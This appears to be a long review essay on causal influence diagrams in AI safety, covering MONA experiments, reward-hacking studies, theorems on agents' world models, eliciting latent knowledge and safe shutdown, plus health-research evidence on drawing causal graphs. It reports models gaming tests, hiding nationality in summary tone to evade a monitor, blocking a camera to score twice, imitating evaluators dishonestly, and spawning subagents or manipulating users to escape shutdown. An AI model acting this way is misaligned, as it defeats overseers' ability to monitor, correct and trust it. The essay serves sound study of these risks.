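MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work only in combination. In the diagram of ordinary training, an action affects later rewards through later states, so the rule allows an incentive to influence both. In MONA's diagram, the only utilities are the current rewards, so the rule excludes an incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still allows an incentive to influence the current approval, which the agent might obtain by misleading the overseer.

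In the first of three environments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

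In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model then decides using only its summary. In the artificial data, an applicant's finances indicate the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always does. A right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

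Ordinary training exceeded this limit while incurring almost no penalties. The model had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, whom it should reject, more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its decisions became much worse. The MONA version reached roughly 0.4, and switching nationalities made little difference.

The third environment is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the first two rows below from the original researchers' released data and trained the agent in the last row.

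| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Ideal approval comes from a known solution to the game, which nobody would have for a realistic task. Heath replaced it with approval from models that had learned to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The resulting agent never hacked, but it rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have learned too little to do either. This leaves open whether imperfect approval preserves the method's safety.

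Two of the original experiments are particularly good tests of the incentive analysis. To test whether MONA works only because the agent never finds the hack, Farquhar and colleagues began training in the camera game with an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack. In the loan environment, they took approval from a fixed copy of the model, which read each summary and made the decision, so the summary could affect approval through that decision. Under the rule, the agent could then have an incentive to influence the decision. The hack returned, as the agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries.

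A drawback of MONA is that an overseer can't approve of a good move whose point she doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that initially looked like a blunder to top players. They proved that the method loses no performance if approval reflects the true future value of each action under an optimal policy. If approval reflects the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because it will usually earn less reward than ordinary training. It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to the tests.

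The argument for MONA depends little on the diagram, since the proof amounts to saying that the agent has no reason to set up a later reward that never counts towards training its current step. The diagram is useful for showing which incentives remain, especially the one on approval. It leaves out the fact that a single network takes every step, so what the network learns from one step can change how it behaves at another. Farquhar and colleagues say that they have removed an incentive but cannot guarantee that the agent won't hack. A short-sighted agent might begin a multi-step hack by accident, or a model's general character might lead it to hack without any reward.

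### Whether training finds the best policy

The graphical rules describe agents that choose optimally. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner made a well-known case against expecting this of trained systems. He argued that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it, and is not necessarily the trained system's goal.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI system whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen the system's tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the system later works out that it could press the button itself, the earlier rewards will not have strengthened any tendency to do so. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

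A defender can accept much of this, because the diagrams are about behaviour. A system whose goal is tidiness and one whose goal is reward will act alike as long as tidying is the best way to earn reward. They will act differently when a better way appears, such as the button, which is when a safety analyst most needs the prediction.

Turner's account also gives a reason to doubt that training finds the best policy, since training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries. Suppose a recommender shows a political post once in every 10,000 recommendations on average, and is trained on 2,000 recommendations. There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 is a political post, in which case the recommender can't learn how many clicks political posts get.

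*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides evidence of this from language models that have to decide whether to abandon a familiar action after it fails. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as expected from their training data. Reinforcement learning moved them towards the optimal policy, so they switched more where it helped and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the original data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, despite its benefits.

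Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a similar problem in text versions of the gridworlds that Langlois and Everitt had drawn on. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward, which differed from a hidden measure of safe behaviour. Training reliably raised the reward but didn't improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. The models could already find a strategy that earned some reward at the start, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. Using larger models or prompting them to explore didn't solve the problem.

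Their tests of models without this extra training show that good behaviour can be misleading. In the off-switch game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure because it didn't resist interruption. In its reasoning, however, it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. After entering the square and being unable to continue, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. An observer who saw only the score might have concluded that the model had no incentive to avoid interruption.

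A mistake in the *MONA* experiments supports Turner more directly. In one run of the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The best policy was then to state the nationality openly, which would also have made the decisions easier. The model still left it unstated and hid it in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and so rarely tried it.

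Defenders of the diagrams can reply that these failures come from weak training, and that more capable systems will come closer to the best policy. The loan environment also offers some support for this. Early in ordinary training, the model's summaries worked by swaying a decision-maker that had no special training. Later, the model became better at reading its own hints, so its summaries and decisions began to depend on each other. This made the hack more like the coordinated strategy that the diagram allows.

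But training doesn't always converge to the best policy. In the third game of Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning converges, but even with unlimited training its average reward is −2.6, when 2.7 is achievable. Developers who want to rely on the limit of training have to know what their algorithm converges to, which may be harder for large language models because they go through several kinds of training in succession.

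A system might also respond to something that the diagram gives it no reason to respond to. For example, a language model might complete fewer coding tasks when the prompt presents them as safety research than when it presents the same tasks as capabilities research, and the gap might grow during reinforcement learning.

If an analyst had drawn this system with completed tasks as its only utility, the rule would exclude a response incentive on the stated purpose of the work, because the purpose gives no useful information about how to complete the tasks. The prediction's failure would have at least two possible explanations. Training might have rewarded something besides completed tasks, in which case the utility node is wrong. Or the model might have carried over an aversion from other tasks, where acting on it had not reduced its reward. The lower score alone wouldn't show which.

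Overall, the evidence supports a weaker assumption than optimality. Reinforcement learning tends to push a system towards whatever earns more reward among the things it already tries. An incentive in the diagram is therefore a reason to expect training to push the system in a certain direction, but its behaviour may take a long time to change, or the push may never occur.

### What would refute a diagram

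A diagram that admits an incentive is very hard to contradict with observed behaviour, because it implies only that some parameterisation would produce the incentive. If a recommender never manipulates anyone, the analyst can say that manipulation would not have increased its reward. To make a prediction that could fail, she has to specify numerical parameters, or at least say which policy would get the most reward.

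*MONA* made such a prediction, and it failed. In an experiment described in the paper's appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the prize more than its rival in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected that ordinary training, which counts rewards from the whole series, would teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, sometimes encoding their limits in the size of an opening bid, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to the learning setup, in which two agents learned at once and the games were much longer.

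That explanation is reasonable, but it shows how a prediction can avoid refutation. Any prediction about a trained system combines a theorem, a diagram and an assumption about training. The theorem isn't in doubt, so if the prediction fails, the diagram or the assumption about training must be wrong, and the analyst can blame whichever is more convenient.

When a trained system behaves in a way the diagram rules out, an analyst can often tell whether the training or the diagram is at fault by measuring how much of the utility in the diagram the system obtains. If another available policy would obtain clearly more, training has fallen short of the optimum, as it did with the auction agents, which gave up bids that had earned them more. If the system does about as well as possible, the diagram is wrong. The fixed copy in the loan environment would have caused this second kind of failure if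 an analyst had used MONA's original diagram, which has no path from the summary to approval through another model's decision.

A diagram that excludes an incentive makes a firmer prediction, but checking whether the variable changes isn't enough to test it, because the variable can also change as a side effect. In the simulated recommenders, for example, Farquhar and colleagues could attribute any remaining drift in preferences to side effects. A sharper test would be to alter the simulator so that changes in preferences no longer affect clicks, and retrain the recommenders. If the path-specific objective has removed the incentive, they should recommend much the same articles as before to users with the same preferences. If their recommendations change, the original recommenders were exploiting the drift, and the diagram is missing a causal path.

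The analyst should also fix the diagram before training begins. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some choice of arrows and utility, so someone who redraws the diagram after each surprise can make it fit almost anything the system does. Langlois and Everitt avoided this problem by deriving a separate diagram from each algorithm's equations. Their prediction about virtual Sarsa could have failed, and the usual explanation at the time implied that it would.

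No such test can show that the diagram was necessary. In the loan environment, the researchers chose data that made nationality useful and a second step that depended on the first. Someone who had read a description of this setup could have predicted the hack just as accurately without a diagram. In a fairer test, one group of analysts would predict a system's behaviour from diagrams and another would predict it from prose, using a training setup that neither group had designed.

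## General theorems proved with the diagrams

A critic can say that the warning about the recommender came from whoever drew its diagram. That objection is harder to make against a theorem that covers every diagram, or every agent, in a broad class. Since 2023, researchers have proved such theorems about what capable agents must know, how well observers can predict them, whether training can make them honest, and what makes an off switch safe. A general theorem can still be trivial if its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion, and some of these proofs barely use the diagrams.

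### What adaptable agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that cope with changes to their environment without retraining. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

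In the theorem, someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, or choose at random between several interventions, and the agent knows what the change is. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, an observer who knows its utility function and which variables exist can work out from the agent's decisions alone how all the variables upstream of the utility affect one another, including their probabilities.

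The main step of the proof is to find the point at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a lawn is healthy, and an observer wants to know how likely the lawn is to be healthy when someone turns on the sprinkler. If the agent guesses "healthy", the observer adds a chance that someone will poison the lawn, which would certainly make it unhealthy, and raises that chance until the agent switches its guess. If it switches at 0.375, the 0.625 chance of no poisoning times the unknown probability must equal 0.5, so the unknown probability is 0.8. The observer repeats this with the sprinkler off, and if the answer is different, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

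The result has exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of outcomes and never the best decision. These exceptions have zero probability if the model's parameters are drawn at random. If the agent's decisions are slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack weak causal links.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent adapts to every intervention. Choosing the best decision after an intervention is close to working out what the intervention does, so an agent that always decides well must contain that information in some form. Richens and other colleagues make a similar point in a later paper, warning that assuming good behaviour under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with".

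Richens and Everitt give two reasons to find their theorem surprising. The first is that adapting to new conditions and discovering causes look like different problems. This is less persuasive when the new conditions are themselves interventions. The second is that a single decision reveals so much, including how variables the agent never observes affect one another. This reason is more convincing, because someone could accept the premises and still expect the decisions to reveal only what affects the utility overall.

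The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing else its utility depends on. This holds for a system that labels X-rays but not for the recommender. The theorem therefore covers only diagrams that admit no instrumental control incentive on any chance node, which excludes the cases the incentive analysis was mainly meant for. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a partial extension from 2025 by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan.

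### A sequel without influence diagrams

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result using no influence diagrams at all. Their agent sees the complete state of an environment whose rules never change, and it has to achieve many different goals there. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then use its choices to estimate the probability $P$ that an action takes the environment from one state to another, with an error of at most

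$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, an observer might ask a robot to pull a lever 100 times and to commit in advance to one of two outcomes, either that a door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more often. She then moves the threshold until the robot changes its choice, and so learns roughly how often the robot's behaviour implies that the door will open.

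If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the door opens half the time, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at 101 steps can be as large as about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so a capable agent may not know that the event can happen. This matters for safety because people often want to extract an agent's knowledge of rare accidents.

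Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

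Some people already believed the conclusion. A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that some best controller follows a fixed rule, which might be to do the same thing in every state, but it is reputed to prove that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. The new theorem challenges this view, but Brooks could reply that a model observers can calculate from an agent's choices need not be one the agent uses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that agents use the model to plan.

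Comparing the two theorems shows what the causal formalism is needed for. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one causes the other, unless someone might intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Stating this conclusion requires some notion of causation, but a causal model of the environment is enough, and neither proof uses the four incentive rules.

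### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Observers can rarely try every intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict after watching an agent only in familiar settings. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model of the world, and that it is right about what its decisions do in those settings, an assumption they call grounding.

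In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Observers know how often each treatment works, but they want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. Two models of the world fit the data perfectly.

| Patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
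|---|---|---|
| Had that blood pressure anyway (40%) | 100% | 50% |
| Had a different blood pressure (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone, once the drug fixes blood pressure, first model | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone, once the drug fixes blood pressure, second model | 40% | 80% |

A system will choose A if it believes the first model and B if it believes the second. We cannot tell from its earlier behaviour which model it believes.

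The proof bounds what the system could believe by filling in the missing cases in the most extreme ways. Among the 40% of patients whose response is known, A's advantage contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the overall average. The other 60% could all do better on A or all do better on B, so the overall average lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If 80% of patients had had that blood pressure originally, with the same success rates, the average would lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and observers could be sure that the system would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can rule out a decision this way.

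If the system knows only that something about a variable has changed, observers who don't know how it interprets the change can't rule out any decision, however much of its earlier behaviour they have seen. One standard test of fairness is whether a decision would have served someone equally well had she belonged to another group. Observers also can't tell from the system's behaviour whether it believes a decision passes this test.

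The limits would probably not surprise a statistician, since Charles Manski and James Robins had derived similar ones for the effects of treatments by 1990. Applying them to what an AI system believes was new. The result is still a useful corrective for anyone who takes good behaviour in testing as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The question concerns an intervention, so it requires some causal framework, but the theorem doesn't rely on any particular diagram. Bellot and colleagues show that an analyst who knows something about the causal structure can narrow the limits.

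This result depends mostly on grounding. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting may be wrong by up to 0.1, the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement indicates health, the lower limit is −0.64. If their relationship is unknown, the limit is −1, which rules nothing out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that this treatment covers only goals that correlate with the intended one, whereas a system might learn a goal that diverges from it completely in new settings. The same objection applies to the 2024 theorem, which takes the agent's utility as given.

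### Training an agent to report what it knows

Developers would like capable agents to share what they know about the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be correct, and a truthful answer as the one that is correct. Developers can't reward either directly when they don't know the truth and can't read the agent's beliefs. They can only reward answers that they evaluate as correct.

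In one of the paper's examples, an agent predicts whether programs are correct, and an engineer marks its predictions. Suppose she makes no mistakes during training but would miss some subtle bugs in programs outside the training data. The agent could learn to report either whether a program is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. Both policies get full marks in training and differ only on programs whose bugs she would miss. The impossibility theorem states that if the training method is indifferent between all agents that do as well as possible in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer.

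The proof constructs these two goals and shows that they have the same best policies in training but not elsewhere. Little remains to prove once someone grants the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The same argument would show that no finite set of photographs can guarantee that an image classifier will work on new kinds of photograph. The danger was also already known, since Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had described an agent that simulates its human evaluator when they introduced the problem in 2021. The argument requires only two scoring rules that agree on some cases and disagree on others, and no causal concepts.

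The paper's abstract is broader than its theorem. The abstract rules out any feedback-based method that depends only on the agent's behaviour and guarantees an honest agent, but a method could depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. If a learning algorithm reliably selects simpler policies, and reporting the truth is simpler than modelling an engineer's blind spots, the same feedback could produce an honest agent every time. Developers could also avoid the result by using feedback about the agent's internal workings that distinguishes the two agents, or by ensuring that the evaluator is never wrong in any setting the agent will face. The theorem also shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, so it would still apply if the chance were one in a billion.

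A companion theorem holds without indifference. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of programs at random, the agent still does best by telling the truth. But if she approves 80% of the programs that have a certain kind of bug, calling them correct earns 0.8 on average and calling them faulty earns 0.2. The causal machinery is useful here because the proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that the agent knows these programs are faulty. Otherwise, its answers might be honest mistakes. The companion theorem therefore also applies only to agents whose answers don't change the world they describe.

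### Three conditions for a safe off switch

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) asked when the ability to shut a system down is enough to protect people. Earlier discussion centred on corrigibility. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues informally described a corrigible system as one that tolerates being switched off, avoids manipulating its programmers, keeps its safety measures working and preserves people's ability to correct it.

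Carey and Everitt replaced this description with a class of diagrams that Carey later called shutdown games. In each, the system acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the system responds. A separate node represents whether the system and any agents it has created actually shut down. The person's utility is set so that 0 is neutral. Carey and Everitt identified three conditions that together guarantee the person an expected utility of at least 0.

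| Condition | What it requires | How a system might violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | if the person requests shutdown, the system and all its subagents stop | starts a copy of itself that keeps running |
| Vigilance | the person requests shutdown whenever, given what she has observed, continuing would be worse for her on average | persuades her that a harmful plan is harmless |
| Caution | if the system shuts down, the person's expected utility is at least 0 | makes itself indispensable |

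The proof is short. If the person is vigilant and the system is obedient, the system stops whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, so she does at least as well as if it always stopped. Caution ensures that her utility would be at least 0 if it always stopped.

Informal discussion was most likely to miss the caution condition. Suppose a system takes over a hospital's records, so that leaving it on does patients 10 units of harm and switching it off does them 50. A vigilant person leaves it on, and the system never disobeys her, but the patients are still worse off than if nobody had installed it.

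Anyone who accepts the three conditions should expect them to be sufficient. The contribution was to find and separate them. Defining them properly required interventions. A system that prevents anyone from requesting shutdown never disobeys an actual request, so Carey and Everitt define obedience by what the system would do if someone intervened to make the request. The proof does not use the diagrams' graphical rules.

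The definitions also show a gap in the incentive analysis. Utility indifference, an older proposal, compensates the system when it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the request, but the system may still create subagents that ignore the request, and it has no reason to keep the person properly informed.

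A less predictable result concerns people who change their minds. Alex Turner had suggested that the point of corrigibility is to leave people in control if their values change, and Michael Dennis had conjectured that it might be the only way to do so. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to this kind of control, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the person less vigilant. Caution isn't required, so a system can leave people in control in this sense and still make itself indispensable.

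They also showed that acting on someone's values is different from leaving her in control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she says. It shuts down whenever she would want it to, but it would fail her completely if she came to care mainly about being obeyed.

The guarantee depends mainly on vigilance, which is a demanding condition. The person must make the right choice with certainty, given her true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to all three conditions, and they also raise the main objection to it. To run it directly, someone would need to know the person's utility function, and the system could then maximise that function with little need for instructions. The guarantee also covers only averages. If a chatbot benefits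 nine users in ten by 1 and harms the tenth by 5, the average is 0.4. Users who can't tell which group they are in count as vigilant even if none of them ever switches it off.

### Fitting a theorem to a system

With a general theorem, the analyst doesn't have to draw every arrow in a system's environment. She only has to decide whether the system belongs to the class the theorem covers, but that decision can depend on a single arrow. Richens and Everitt's theorem could apply to the system that predicts bankruptcies if nobody acts on its predictions, but not if investors do. No proof about the class can establish whether investors act on the predictions.

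Some of the conditions are also hardest to check where they matter most. For example, to learn whether their evaluator made predictable mistakes in training, developers have to find errors that the evaluator missed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the problem of granularity remains even though the theorem covers every diagram of the right kind.

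Whether a system counts as obedient when told to shut down can depend on how the analyst defines one node. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Suppose a system has hired an outside company's software to finish a task, and the software keeps running after the system stops. The system is disobedient if the analyst counts the software as a subagent and obedient if she counts it as part of the environment, and the proof is equally valid either way.

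## Whether the drawing of diagrams can be checked and taught

If modelling is the scarce skill, as the sceptic says, it matters whether people can learn it and whether anyone can tell a good diagram from a bad one. Most of the evidence comes from health research, where people have used causal graphs, without decision or utility nodes, since the 1990s. AI safety researchers have mainly offered advice on how to draw the diagrams.

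### What a modeller has to know

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would supply more systematic principles for drawing diagrams. Kenton and colleagues offered some in 2022. Their method for finding agents works out the arrows by experiment but takes the variables as given, so their advice is about choosing variables:

- A variable should be something the analyst is concerned about, either as a means the agent might use or as something valuable in itself.
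- It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to set it.
- Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping.
- No value of one variable should rule out a value of another (Halpern and Hitchcock's rule about logical independence).
- The analyst should be clear about whether she is drawing an ordinary variable or a mechanism.

Suppose someone proposes a node for "trust" in a diagram of a chatbot and its user. An analyst could measure trust with a survey or by counting how often the user follows the chatbot's advice, and the two methods might give different results. She could raise trust by showing the user the chatbot's record or by having a friend vouch for the chatbot, and these might affect the user differently. If the node's only values are "trusts" and "distrusts", neither describes a user with no opinion.

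The advice about mechanisms comes from a mistake in the group's own work. Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as a decision node, and Kenton and colleagues point out that readers could take their diagram to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts.

Most of this is easy to teach, and a colleague could apply it as a checklist without knowing the system well. But the checklist mainly catches faults in variables that someone has already proposed.

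Specifying the time each variable refers to can also reveal something new. Reisach, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*, argue that causal graphs without times are ambiguous and that the ban on loops in them is hard to justify. They propose variables that refer to quantities at stated times. For example, the diagram for the 2019 calorie recommender has one node for the user's physical activity. If advice to eat less left the user too tired to exercise, the analyst couldn't draw an arrow for that effect without making a loop. If she splits the node into past and later activity, as with the recommender's two opinion nodes, she can ask whether the advice affects later activity.

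### Several diagrams for one system

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure of the structure repeat the analysis for several possible structures, since each analysis takes little time.

In a version of the calorie recommender that separates past from later activity, past activity affects the step count and later activity. The app estimates walking distance from the step count, and the system observes both figures before it recommends a calorie intake. The recommendation and later activity determine fitness, which is the utility. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether to add two arrows. The recommendation might affect later activity, and the distance estimate might also use satellite positioning, which would give it a direct arrow from past activity.

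| Does the diagram admit... | Neither arrow | Advice affects activity | Distance uses satellites | Both arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| value of information for past activity? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| value of information for the distance estimate? | no | no | yes | yes |
| an instrumental control incentive on later activity? | no | yes | no | yes |
| an instrumental control incentive on the recorded step count? | no | no | no | no |

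The first and last answers hold under all four structures. The other two each depend on one arrow, so the analyst knows what to investigate. An engineer can settle the question about satellites by reading the app's code, but the question about tiredness requires a study of users.

Ten uncertain arrows would give 1,024 diagrams, but she rarely needs to check them all. As in the comparison of training setups, adding arrows can't remove an instrumental control incentive. So if the diagram with all ten arrows doesn't admit the incentive, no diagram does, and if the diagram with none of them admits it, every diagram does. The same shortcut works for value of information unless some of the uncertain arrows are information links, because an extra observation can make another observation useless. If she is unsure which way an arrow points, she needs a separate diagram for each direction.

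Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020) developed a related procedure for epidemiology, called DAGWOOD, which starts from the analyst's own graph and reveals many of its hidden assumptions. An incentive analyst could similarly list each missing arrow that would change her answer if she added it. In the first version of the calorie diagram, the system lacks an incentive on later activity only because the diagram has no arrow from the recommendation to that activity.

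An answer that holds in every listed structure can still fail in one that nobody listed. If the company measured fitness with the same tracker, a later step count, which none of the four diagrams contains, would lie between the recommendation and the utility, and the system could have an incentive to influence it.

### How health researchers use their graphs

Epidemiologists mostly draw causal graphs to decide which variables to adjust for. A confounder, which affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, can create a misleading association between them. The graph shows which variables a researcher has to hold constant to remove that association.

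*Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using such graphs. Only 62% made a graph available, and 21% stated which causal effect they wanted to estimate. Of the 144 articles with graphs, eight cited evidence for at least one arrow. None of the 234 reported checking a graph against the data.

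Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, found similar problems in 72 graphs from four leading medical journals. Researchers cited published evidence for the arrows in 11 of the graphs, and stated that they had drawn the graph when they designed the study for 26. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those the graph implied. Sometimes they lacked the data, but 23 of the studies adjusted for variables that the graph gave no reason to include.

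The main argument for causal influence diagrams is that drawing one exposes assumptions to criticism, so how researchers use them matters, even if a defender can say that these researchers used a good method badly. In health research, many readers never saw the graph, and those who did usually got no reasons for its arrows. Even Tennant and colleagues made mistakes on 56 of the 144 graphs when they first counted the nodes and arrows, and more often on the larger ones. They still think the benefits for transparency are harder to dispute than the benefits for accuracy, which remain contested.

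They advise assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is a good reason to omit it, but the typical graph in their review had 12 variables and left out more than half of the possible arrows. The advice works in epidemiology because a researcher can still use a graph with every arrow, by adjusting for everything that came before the supposed cause. A causal influence diagram can exclude incentives only through its missing arrows, so an incentive analyst needs to justify her omissions even more than an epidemiologist does.

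Some omissions can be tested against data. In *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics*, a registered report, the researchers listed every pair of variables that their graph implied should be unrelated once certain others were known, then checked the data for correlations. Where they found a clear correlation, they added a connection that seemed plausible. Their original graph had assumed that features of a trial, such as randomisation and blinding, did not affect one another. But they had classified every trial without a control group as neither randomised nor blinded, so these variables were related by definition. Applying the rule about logical independence would have revealed this before anyone looked at the data.

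The same test applies to the five-node recommender diagram, which omits four of its ten possible arrows. For example, it has no arrow from users' original opinions to the posts, so among users with the same profile in the system's model, the choice of post should be unrelated to their original opinions. If a survey found a relationship, the system would probably be getting information about users from somewhere else. The test can't confirm the arrows the analyst drew, and it can't always reveal a hidden common cause, such as users' temperament in the earlier example.

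### Whether people can learn to draw them

Ellison (2021), in *Might Temporal Logic Improve the Specification of Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs)?*, tried to teach 85 medical students to draw causal diagrams using a rule about time. Variables that come before the supposed cause are possible confounders, those between the cause and the outcome are probably mediators, and those after the outcome are its consequences. Of the 66 students who completed a graph, 61 put at least one variable in the wrong category, and 50 drew graphs that would have led to biased estimates. When students sorted the variables into categories without drawing a graph, 47 of the 71 who finished did so in ways that would have led to biased estimates, so drawing did not obviously help.

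The students misclassified 56 of 115 mediators but only 8 of 261 confounders. This is a problem for incentive analysis because a variable can have an instrumental control incentive only if it is a kind of mediator, lying between the decision and the utility. The students were beginners on one course, and professionals who know their own system should do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people can draw a correct graph once they know the rules.

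Working with experts may help. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a four-phase procedure. Experts brainstorm a first graph, refine it for a particular outcome, and comment on graphs that the researchers drew from the literature. The researchers then combine features of all the proposals into a final set of graphs, which preserves some of the disagreement for later analysis. Guidance of this kind is still scarce. The 2024 review *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* covers only eleven papers and resources.

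A stronger test would be to have many analysts independently draw a graph of the same system. The nearest evidence compares whole analyses rather than graphs. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* gave 146 teams the same causal question and the same data. When the teams had few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, with extreme results outside that range. *Let's DAG in* describes a similar project in which 174 teams analysed the same two datasets, and some found effects in opposite directions, largely because they included different variables. It argues that graphs would help reviewers tell a statistical mistake from a disagreement about assumptions. That seems likely, but graphs could make the disagreement easier to see without reducing it.

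### An older argument about causal graphs

Philosophers and statisticians argued about causal graphs long before anyone applied them to AI. The sceptic's premise is that causal conclusions need causal assumptions, or as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put it, "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl's defence of graphs is compatible with that premise, since he holds that people can criticise and partly test assumptions once they are explicit.

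Other critics thought the assumptions were unclear even once drawn. According to Everitt and colleagues, Heckerman and Shachter objected in 1995 that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes obscure, and asked what it would mean to change someone's sex. They preferred to give each possible intervention its own decision node. They also used a form of influence diagram in which every variable downstream of a decision is a fixed function of its causes. The statistician Philip Dawid replied in 2002 that this form makes modellers specify functions they may know nothing about, and that the choice of functions can change the answer to a question about what would have happened.

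Dawid's objection applies to the instrumental control incentive, whose definition involves such a question. Suppose a system shows each user one of two posts, and after either post half of the users are calm and half are heated. The system earns 1 if a log of the user's mood is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the log is always right. In one model, the post has no effect on anyone's mood. In the other, switching the post would reverse every user's mood. If each user can see only one post, no experiment can distinguish these models.

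The definition compares what the system earns with what it would earn if the log contained the entry that the other post would have produced, while the user's actual mood stayed the same. In the first model the log would still be right, so there is no incentive on it, but in the second the log would be wrong, so there is one. The graphical rule avoids the problem only because it makes the weaker claim that the diagram admits the incentive.

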